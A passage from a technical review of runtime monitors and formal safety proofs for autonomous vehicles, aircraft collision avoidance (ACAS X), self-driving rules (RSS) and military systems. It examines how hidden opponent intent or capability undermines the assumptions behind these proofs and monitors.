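An offline proof removes the need to check each command and to have a fallback for bad ones. It also finds faults before flight, whereas a monitor would find them one at a time in the air. The model monitor and the prediction monitor are still just as necessary, because the proof assumes the modelled physics and a bounded opponent. The proof also covers only states in which J is true, and it treats the network as a function on real numbers. Computers round, so the function that runs is slightly different, and an engineer might keep the controller monitor anyway because it takes so little computation.

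### Bounds that cost probability

Among other limitations, candidate sets rely on a finite list of candidates and exact sensor readings. Feng and colleagues, whose train learns its braking strength from measurements, replace the list with a continuous range for each unknown and allow for sensor noise.

In exchange, the method accepts a small chance of error, which it treats as a budget. An episode might start with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁷, and each tightening of a bound uses up part of it. When the budget runs out, the machine continues with the bounds it has. The learner decides when to tighten a bound, but it must decide without seeing the measured values, and it may use each measurement in only one cycle. Otherwise it could collect many readings and keep the one that permits the boldest action, as a researcher might report only the favourable trials.

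Feng and colleagues compared learners with no monitor, with fixed bounds in the style of Justified Speculative Control, and with bounds that tighten. These are averages over three training runs in two of their simulations:

| Task | Bounds | Reward after training | Crashes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a river at night by a bridge in an unknown place | no monitor | 3.9 | 326 |
| | fixed | −5.0 | 0 |
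| | tightening | 4.2 | 0 |
| Avoid another aircraft | no monitor | 6.7 | 987 |
| | fixed | 4.5 | 0 |
| | tightening | 6.6 | 0 |

With fixed bounds, the robot never learned where the bridge was, so it never crossed. With tightening bounds, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. Monitoring took at most 15 per cent of the training time.

The absence of crashes is good evidence that the method works in these simulations, but a few thousand episodes per run cannot confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, which rests on the theorem. The failure budget still matters in practice. On one kind of railway track, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes in training, while a budget of 10⁻⁵ led to none.

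Of these experiments, the aircraft task comes closest to including an opponent with a hidden purpose. The intruder either is compliant and never accelerates towards the other aircraft's altitude, or may do anything within its physical limits. A radio call after 5 seconds and an analysis of the intruder's path after 10 seconds give evidence of which it is. Feng and colleagues assume that each signal wrongly marks an intruder as compliant with probability 10⁻⁴, independently of the other. Relying on one signal would exceed the budget a thousandfold, but the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸, which is within the budget.

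The two aircraft meet after 40 seconds, and the intruder can accelerate vertically at 3 metres per second squared. If the intruder starts out higher, then with 30 seconds left the monitor has to allow for ½ · 3 · 30² = 1,350 metres of unexpected descent. Once both signals indicate compliance, the monitor no longer needs this allowance, and the aircraft can manoeuvre more gently.

However, both signals depend on the intruder's behavior, so a hostile pilot can imitate a compliant one by answering the radio properly and flying the same way for ten seconds. A compliant intruder passes each test with probability 0.9, so a perfect imitator passes both with probability 0.81, and the assumed 10⁻⁸ does not apply to it. The simulation did not include such a pilot, since each intruder kept the acceleration it chose at the start.

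## Statistical estimates of hidden intent and capability

A drone that circles at 30 metres per second, exactly the limit in the safety proof, passes every check described so far, whether 30 is its top speed or it could dive at 60. If one in ten such drones attacks, a monitor that raises no alarm until the dive doesn't help the operator decide whether to evade earlier. An estimate of the probability of an attack does help, because the operator can decide without being certain. If evading prevents a hit, and a hit is 20 times as bad as an evasion, then evading is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 5 per cent.

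Statistical estimates can also be based on evidence too weak to prove a breach. In the earlier example, a drone flew at 32 metres per second, and eleven seconds had to pass before the readings could contradict the assumed limit of 30. An estimate of the drone's speed could make a breach look likely sooner.

### Confidence in a proof's assumptions

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that a safety proof applies at the present moment. Their method has three steps:

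1. Verify the system and write down the assumptions that the proof needs as a formula, such as A₁ ∧ A₂.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and calibrate it on recorded runs. A monitor is calibrated if the assumption is true in 80 per cent of the cases in which the monitor outputs 0.8.
3. Combine the outputs according to the formula. For A₁ ∧ A₂ the simplest rule is to multiply, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

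The proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions are true, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. If the combined confidence overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most 0.05, it also overstates the probability of safety by at most 0.05. The confidence could still be far too low, for example if the system usually stays safe after an assumption fails. To limit that error too, Ruchkin and colleagues require that the model cover most safe behaviour and that violated assumptions usually lead to failure.

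Their error bounds for the product also assume that A₁ and A₂ are independent once the combined confidence is known. They call this conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation, but for "and" it seems to be conservative when they do share one. If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9 and always fail together, both hold with probability 0.9, while the product gives a more cautious 0.81.

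A shared cause of failure is dangerous when the formula contains "or", as when the proof needs only one of two sensors to work. If each sensor works with a probability of 0.9 and they fail independently, at least one works with a probability of 0.99. If they fail only together, because a single jammer disables both, that probability is 0.9, so failure is ten times as likely as calculated. An opponent is an obvious candidate for the shared cause.

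### Two simulated vehicles

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles steered by neural networks. One is a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it must gather speed on the opposite slope and reach the top within 110 steps. The other is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay 10 to 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. For each, one monitor estimated whether the vehicle had started from, or was now in, a state that the proof covers. A second monitor tested whether the vehicle's recent motion fitted the model. The car's motion did not fit if the hill was steeper than assumed, and the underwater vehicle's did not fit if a fin was stuck.

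The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. "Ranking" is the chance that a monitor gives a safe case higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. "Overconfidence" is the largest amount by which average confidence exceeded the actual share of safe outcomes in any of ten confidence ranges.

| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: overconfidence | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: overconfidence |
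|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Combining the monitors improved the ranking in both cases, though multiplying their outputs helped only a little for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate need recordings of both monitors running together, whereas engineers can develop the monitors separately if they multiply the outputs.

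An overconfidence of 0.18 is large for a safety decision, since a reported confidence of 90 per cent could mean a true probability of 72 per cent. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overstating confidence. This removed the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car, because the motion monitor became more overconfident in its outputs above 0.9. They suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

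In these tests, the simulator randomly picked one of two hills and randomly jammed a fin in about a third of the dives, so the calibration data and the test data came from the same source.

### Learned models with uncertain probabilities

A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, while an observer sees only signals that depend on the state. From the signals so far, a monitor can calculate the probability of each hidden state and then the risk, meaning the probability of a safety violation within a set number of steps. A hidden state could represent an opponent's intent.

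The difficulty is getting the probabilities. A model learned from recordings may be badly wrong about rare states, which are often the dangerous ones. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, therefore learn an interval for each probability. Suppose a vehicle at the edge of a runway either waits or crosses, and the present interval for crossing is 0.1 to 0.9, with a weight equal to 20 earlier observations. In ten new observations the vehicle crosses five times. The new limits are

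`(20 · 0.1 + 5)/30 ≈ 0.23` and `(20 · 0.9 + 5)/30 ≈ 0.77`

Each interval also has a lower weight, which replaces the higher one when new data fall outside the interval, so surprising data have more effect. The monitor reports the highest risk possible for probabilities within the intervals. States with little data keep wide intervals, so their risk estimates tend to be high.

Skurka and colleagues proved that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows, provided the learned model has the same states as the real system. They compared their monitors with an ideal one that receives the same signals but has the true probabilities. In a simulation of two robots that might collide, an ordinary learned model underestimated the risk in almost half of the tests, usually by a little. The interval model almost always overestimated it. Each of its estimates took about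 20 milliseconds in a similar test, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model.

The interval monitor noticeably underestimated the risk in a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner lacked some of the variables. A model with no variable for intent is incomplete in the same way. On the largest models, all monitors were far from the ideal one. The method also learns from simulated runs in which the true state is known, and a simulated opponent behaves only as its programmer specified.

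*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) adds a check on the finished monitor. The monitor counts as correct if, for every observation sequence up to a given length, it always raises an alarm when the risk is above one threshold and never does when the risk is below another. This check is also relative to the model.

### The monitor as an imperfect sensor

Another approach treats the whole monitor as a sensor that is sometimes wrong. Al-Eryani describes how Kaczmarek derives a limit on the probability of failure over a finite period from a monitor's measured rates of missed and false alarms and the time it takes to detect a problem.

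If a machine meets ten dangerous situations on a mission and its monitor misses 1 per cent of them, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of its alarms also come too late for the fallback controller to respond, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent. A monitor that seems reliable for one event may therefore be inadequate for a mission. These calculations assume that the ten situations are independent, which is doubtful if one opponent causes all of them.

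### Estimating a pursuer's limits with decoys

Stagg and Peterson (2026), in *Inferring Turn-Rate-Limited Engagement Zones with Sacrificial Agents for Safe Trajectory Planning*, send cheap aircraft towards an interceptor to estimate what it can do. Each decoy flies in a straight line, and the only observation is whether the interceptor hits it and, if so, where.

The unknowns are the interceptor's launch position, heading, tightest turn, range and speed. The interceptor can reach a point if the shortest path there, an arc followed by a straight line, is no longer than its range. A program starts from many guesses at the unknowns, adjusts each to fit the results of all decoy flights so far, and keeps those that fit. It selects an informative route for the next decoy and repeats the process until the guesses agree closely. Valuable aircraft then avoid every danger zone implied by the remaining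 guesses, much as a controller with several candidate models takes only actions that are safe under all of them.

In simulations, five to twelve decoys were enough to recover the parameters accurately. However, hits and misses alone cannot reveal the interceptor's speed, because a faster interceptor that launches later produces the same results. Stagg and Peterson therefore add the launch time, which a microphone or infrared camera might detect. If the interceptor flies 6 kilometres and hits a decoy 20 seconds after launch, its speed was 300 metres per second.

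The method assumes that the interceptor always hits a decoy if it can. An opponent can break this assumption and hide a 10-kilometre range by not firing at decoys more than 6 kilometres away. Decoys that pass at 8 kilometres then survive, so the program counts them as out of range and rejects the true figure. More decoys would bring the remaining estimates closer together without making them correct, and the planned route might pass 8 kilometres from the launcher, within its actual range.

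A hit is much harder for an opponent to fake than a miss. But the longest hit observed gives only a lower limit on the opponent's range, just as the highest speed observed gives only a lower limit on its top speed. Planning a safe route requires an upper limit on the range.

### A Bayes calculation that changes nothing

Suppose that 10 per cent of the drones approaching a vehicle are hostile, so the odds are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule updates these odds as follows:

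`new odds = old odds × P(observations | hostile) / P(observations | harmless)`

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a drone follows the road at 25 metres per second for a minute. If hostile and harmless drones would each fly this way with a probability of 0.2, the ratio is 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 and the probability that the drone is hostile stays at 10 per cent. Another minute of the same behaviour would again leave the odds unchanged. This is the statistical counterpart of the theorem that no monitor can distinguish runs with the same readings.

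The estimate is still useful for decisions, since a 10 per cent risk justifies evasion under the costs given at the beginning. But the 10 per cent comes entirely from the prior, which is based on earlier encounters or intelligence reports, and observing this drone cannot correct it.

A test that hostile and harmless drones respond to differently would change the odds of hostile intent. Suppose that in past encounters 90 per cent of harmless drones turned aside after a radio warning, but only 30 per cent of hostile ones did. If this drone turns aside, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and the probability of hostile intent falls from 10 per cent to about 3.6 per cent.

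If the hostile operators learn about the test and also turn aside 90 per cent of the time, the correct ratio is 1 again, but a monitor that uses the old figures still divides the odds by three each time. After the drone has turned aside five times, the monitor calculates a probability of about 0.05 per cent that it is hostile, while the correct figure is still 10 per cent. The vehicle would then decide not to evade, and would be worse off than without the monitor.

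### Error rates against an opponent who chooses

The main objection to all these methods is that error rates measured on past behaviour need not hold for an opponent who chooses its behaviour. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound that shows how much depends on this:

`P(missed alarm) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + d`

Here δ is the chosen error rate, n is the number of recorded cases used for calibration, and d measures how much the present situation differs from the recorded ones, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). With δ = 0.05 and n = 99, the bound is 6 per cent plus d. An opponent who approaches in a way that never appears in the records can push d to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

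As an example of a falsifiable assumption, Li and colleagues give the requirement that new data follow the same distribution as the old, since statistical tests can detect a change. But those tests need data from after the change, which an opponent can withhold until it attacks. Al-Eryani objects that random errors have a rate from which one can calculate a limit on risk, whereas an adversary has no such rate.

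Past behaviour is real evidence about opponents who don't know how the monitor works or can't change their habits quickly. Against an informed opponent, it is best to use probabilities only for things the opponent doesn't control, such as sensor noise, and not to average over its choices. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses models of this type, in which some steps have probabilities and others are free choices. A cautious monitor can then calculate the risk for the worst choice.

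Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of straight approaches and 40 per cent of approaches from behind buildings. If 95 per cent of past attackers flew straight and the rest came from behind buildings, its average miss rate is about 3 per cent. An attacker who knows these figures will come from behind buildings, so 40 per cent is the rate to plan for. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) applies similar worst-case reasoning to a machine's own software, setting a single limit on the failure probability that holds for every program in a class that might propose the machine's actions. Doing the same for an opponent would require defining a class of possible behaviours, and a concealed capability may lie outside it.

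Engineers can also design tests that put an adversary at a disadvantage if it hides its intent or capability. For example, an air-defence crew that cannot tell decoys from valuable aircraft will let real attackers through if it holds fire to conceal its range. The vehicle that needs 8 seconds to reach cover could warn drones to stay 2 kilometres away. A hostile drone that complies may have hidden its intent from the monitor, but it would have to fly faster than 250 metres per second to reach the vehicle in time.

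## Case studies and surveys: aircraft, roads and current practice

The water tank and the pursuit vehicle were designed to be simple enough to prove things about. Researchers have also applied dL to systems that others built for different purposes, including a collision-avoidance system for airliners and a set of driving rules for automated cars. These studies show which assumptions about other agents a proof of a real design still relies on.

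### Collision advice for pilots

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to replace a system from the 1970s, tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot when a collision looks possible. Its 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", concern only vertical speed. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

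ACAS X picks its advisories from a table of scores. The table divides possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, far too many to put into a theorem prover. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore left the table out of the proof in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, which is the set of situations in which following that advisory prevents a near collision. They proved these regions correct in KeYmaera X, then checked whether the table ever gives an advisory outside its safe region.

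The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight on, with constant horizontal and vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot of the ownship starts to comply within a set delay, typically 5 seconds, and then accelerates vertically at g/4 or more. If v is the present vertical speed, u the advised one and a the minimum acceleration, the ownship gains at least this much height in t seconds:

`v·t + a·t²/2` until it reaches u, and `u·t − (u − v)²/(2a)` after that

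Suppose two aircraft are in level flight at the same altitude, approaching each other at 800 feet per second, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating upward at g/4, the ownship needs about 5.55 seconds to gain 100 feet, and the aircraft must still be more than 500 feet apart by then. The advisory is therefore safe if they are at least 4,950 feet apart when the pilot reacts. If the pilot first flies level for 5 seconds, they must start at least 8,950 feet apart.

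This definition of the safe region contains a quantifier, "at every future moment", so a computer can't evaluate it directly. KeYmaera X removed such a quantifier automatically for the tank, but doing so here would have taken unreasonably long. Jeannin and colleagues instead wrote a quantifier-free version by hand and proved the two equivalent.

### What the advice tables contained

The comparison covered the 648 billion situations for which version 13 of the tables stores scores, and took about eight days on 480 processor cores. Jeannin and colleagues counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the proved condition while another available advisory passed it. The ranges below come from repeating the check with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration.

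| Condition on the advisory | Counterexamples | Situations where no advisory passed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe even if the pilot follows it forever | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| Safe, or correctable by a later advisory | 32 to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The first row covers only the roughly 196 billion situations in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict". Most of its counterexamples are probably not dangerous. ACAS X deliberately starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, because pilots may stop listening to a system that interrupts them too often. When Jeannin and colleagues ran many of these cases through the full system, later advisories resolved many of them. This led them to the weaker condition in the second row, which is meant to detect points of no return.

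A counterexample in the second row need not end in a near collision, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. But some counterexamples were real faults. In one, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The ownship is 600 feet below the intruder and climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, while the intruder descends at 1,500. Without any advice, the ownship would pass about 560 feet above the intruder 20 seconds later. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at g/4, the ownship rises only another 68 feet, and the two pass about 32 feet apart vertically.

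The ACAS X developers had found this behaviour independently by simulation and were already correcting it in a later version. A later advisory could still have prevented the near collision.

In another case, which is harder to correct, an intruder is 300 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The ownship is descending at 2,000, and the table's advisory is to maintain that descent. The strongest descent advisory is for only 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder can catch up even if the pilot obeys it. Advice to climb would have resolved the encounter.

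This is a thorough test of the tables, but it does not prove that their advice is safe. Jeannin and colleagues checked only the stored points, whereas ACAS X also interpolates between them. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. Every count in the table also depends on the intruder flying straight, so an opponent who turns or climbs could cause an advisory that passed the comparison to fail.

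### Intruders that manoeuvre

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, remove part of this assumption by using differential game logic, which lets the intruder make its own choices. They prove that the ownship has a winning strategy against all of those choices.

In the vertical version, the ownship commits to an acceleration. The intruder may then change its own acceleration any number of times, up to a limit c in either direction, before the ownship can respond. This order is realistic because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

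The ownship's winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c, where a is again the minimum acceleration from the advisory, until its vertical speed relative to the intruder reaches the advised value, and then to accelerate at c. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction as hard as it can, the ownship still accelerates away from it at a during the first phase. The old safe region therefore remains correct, provided the advised speed is relative to the intruder.

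With a and c both equal to g/4, the strategy requires the pilot to accelerate at g/2, twice the strength that the aviation authority assumes. A pilot who accelerates at only g/4 while the intruder does the same gains no separation speed. The theorem also requires the ownship to be able to accelerate at a + c. If its limit is g/2, the proof does not cover an intruder that can exceed g/4.

Cleaveland and colleagues point out that some limit of this kind is unavoidable, since no strategy lets the ownship escape an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable. They consider it reasonable to assume that the ownship knows c from the intruder's aircraft type. Like the maximum speed in the pursuit example, this is an assumption about the adversary. A modified aircraft of a familiar type would make it false without any sign in the earlier readings.

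In another version, the intruder controls how fast the two aircraft approach each other horizontally, from zero to a maximum, but may not turn round and chase the ownship. Cleaveland and colleagues state that this restriction keeps the intruder from being fully adversarial. None of their models lets the intruder manoeuvre both vertically and horizontally, although a real pilot can do both at once.

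One of the later models comes close to including a monitor. The ownship uses an estimate of the intruder's maximum acceleration and may revise its strategy when the intruder exceeds that estimate. This could make the ownship's manoeuvres gentler in ordinary encounters. However, the winning strategy in the proof uses the worst case c as the estimate, and c stays fixed. The theorem does not cover an intruder whose acceleration exceeds c.

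These models suit civil aviation, their intended use. Cleaveland and colleagues expect that no real intruder will try to collide, and they include hostile-looking moves because a confused pilot might make them. For a military aircraft, the same proof would need a value of c based on the opponent's maximum capability, and a model in which the opponent can pursue the aircraft.

### Driving rules and what they assume

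Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules on which Mobileye bases its self-driving car. It defines a safe distance between two cars. While they keep that distance, each may accelerate or brake freely within stated limits. When the distance becomes too short, the responsible car must begin a "proper response", in the simplest case braking, within a reaction time ρ.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, formalised these rules in dL and proved them safe for cars in a single lane. For a car that follows another, the safe distance is

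`v₁ρ + Aρ²/2 + (v₁ + Aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)`

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front car, A is the greatest acceleration, b the weakest braking that the rear car's response may use, and B the hardest braking of which the front car is capable. (The paper prints the second term without ρ², which makes no difference when ρ is one second.)

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, A = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the rear car travels 21.5 metres while accelerating at A for one second, then 66.1 metres while braking at b, for a total of 87.6 metres. The front car, braking at B, stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 62.6 metres.

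Strauss and Mitsch also proved that this distance is optimal. With any shorter initial gap, some behaviour within the limits leads to a collision. The formula therefore includes no reserve for a front car that brakes harder than B. If that car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres. A rear car that does only what the rules require then has 5 metres too little to stop and hits the front car at about 6.3 metres per second.

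When two cars approach each other in the same lane, RSS requires both to brake, and the safe distance includes the stopping distance of each. With the same numbers, that distance is about 175 metres. But if the oncoming driver accelerates for a second, as RSS permits, and then doesn't brake, the cars collide about 3.4 seconds after braking should have begun, with the automated car still moving at 9.5 metres per second and the other at 23. The proof relies on the other driver's cooperation, as it does with the vessel that must give way at sea.

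The proofs do not cover sideways motion, which Strauss and Mitsch leave to future work. A car can change its sideways direction without stopping first, so the arguments for motion along the lane do not transfer easily. The theorems therefore do not apply when a driver cuts in from the next lane at close range, which is one of the easier ways to force an automated car into a short gap.

The paper is also inconsistent about the front car's minimum acceleration. Its formula for the proper response sets the minimum at B, which would force the car to speed up sharply, and the printed monitor repeats this condition. The explanation in the appendix uses −B, which is the intended value. The formula is probably a misprint, but if the proved model contained it too, the theorem would not cover a front car that keeps braking after the gap has become too short.

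### Monitors as test verdicts

The model of RSS permits a range of accelerations, whereas a program has to select one. Strauss and Mitsch connect the two in three steps:

1. They replace the free choices with definite ones, for example "the rear car always accelerates at A and the front car always brakes at B". Differential refinement logic, an extension of dL, then serves to prove that the definite controller reaches only states that the original model can reach. The safety theorem carries over.
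2. They translate the result into Python and prove that every state the Python program reaches is also reachable in the hybrid program. This proof treats the computer's numbers as exact real numbers, so unlike VeriPhy it does not account for rounding.
3. They run the program in a simulation, while ModelPlex monitors compare each step with the model.

Because of the first two steps, a collision in the simulation is also a counterexample to the formal model. An engineer can therefore use the method before the safety proof is finished. Translating an unproved model and looking for collisions is often quicker than working out why a proof attempt has stalled.

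The monitors help to locate the fault after a collision. If a monitor raised an alarm before the collision, the controller did something that the model doesn't allow. If there was no alarm, every step fitted the model, so the model itself allows collisions and its safety claim is false. A monitor derived from an unproved model can't protect a car, but it can still distinguish these two cases.

In one simulated test, Strauss and Mitsch gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step when it should have been braking. The monitor raised an alarm at that step and identified the violated condition. Braking immediately would have prevented a collision, but the car continued under the faulty controller and hit the one ahead.

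Another test used the monitorable model to choose parameters. Two cars drove towards each other with a reaction time of 1 second in one run and 6 seconds in another. They stopped much closer together with the shorter time. Both settings are safe according to the theorem, but passengers might not accept both.

The tests are illustrations, and the paper gives no error rates. Strauss and Mitsch designed the scenarios by hand and name automated search for failures as future work. The simulated cars follow the model's equations of motion, so the tests can reveal a wrong controller or rule, but not whether real tyres on a wet road behave as the equations predict.

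### The assumptions researchers write down

ACAS X and RSS have unusually explicit assumptions about other agents. A survey by Li and colleagues shows what researchers assume more generally. It lists 423 assumptions and the 321 guarantees they support, drawn from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of these papers, 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with runtime assurance.

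Li and colleagues read each paper for claims about a system's behaviour and for the assumptions behind those claims, including implicit ones. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, which they grouped into four categories. Two people coded a sample of 10 to 20 per cent to check consistency. Because an assumption can have several tags, the shares below are of the 637 tags applied.

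| Category | Share of tags | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The model's equations fit the machine |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other agents, human behaviour, faults |
| Physical | 18.7% | Starting state, timing, limits of the motors |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensor error, reliable detection of obstacles |

The tag for the environment and other agents makes up 7.1 per cent, or about 45 of the 637. This may understate how many proofs depend on the behaviour of opponents and bystanders, because a model that leaves out other agents assumes that none will interfere, and an assumption nobody had to write down is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues also warn that their broadest tag, for properties of the chosen model, may include assumptions that belong under narrower ones. It accounts for 35.5 per cent.

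They found that papers often leave assumptions about sensors unstated, even when the guarantee depends on accurate measurements. Assumptions about neural networks also often go unstated, and many papers treat a network as just another smooth function. Many safety guarantees hold only if the machine starts within a particular set of states. This restriction matters in the comparison with the ACAS X tables, where over 10 billion of the stored situations had no advisory that met the proved conditions.

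The survey examined whether assumptions can be expressed in a formal language, a precondition for checking them automatically, but did not count how many are monitored while a machine runs. Its sample favours papers with explicit guarantees. Only 1 per cent of the guarantee tags concerned security, partly because the survey excluded security research.

For the conditions that papers do state, Li and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a guarantee weakens when an assumption is slightly false. In the two-car example, the analysis would report that each extra unit of braking by the front car reduces the rear car's safety margin by a few metres. An engineer could then decide which assumptions need a generous bound and which need a monitor.

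### Weapons and live opponents

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires realistic testing to ensure that these systems work as intended against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The systems must also complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must end it or ask an operator before continuing.

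A runtime monitor could check the limits on time and area quite directly, because the weapon can measure both, and the fallback would be to end the engagement. The requirement about adaptive adversaries is different, because a test shows only how the weapon did against countermeasures that the testers thought of and could imitate, and would not reveal a mode that an opponent is saving for wartime. The directive does not prescribe formal proofs or monitors derived from them.

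Combat aircraft already use runtime assurance in a broader sense. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on American F-16 fighters, in service since 2014, predicts the aircraft's path and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. It resembles Simplex, with the pilot in place of the unverified controller. Its problem is easier than that of a system for combat, where an opponent can change its behaviour to exploit the rule.

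In 2023, machine-learning programs also flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the modified F-16 were the last safeguard and could take over at any time.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a monitor derived from a safety proof against a live opponent trying to defeat it. The closest examples are the robot experiments with VeriPhy, in which researchers moved an obstacle towards the robot, and the simulation with a malicious obstacle, which ended in a collision. The evidence on how such monitors perform against adversaries therefore consists of theorems, simulations and small laboratory trials.
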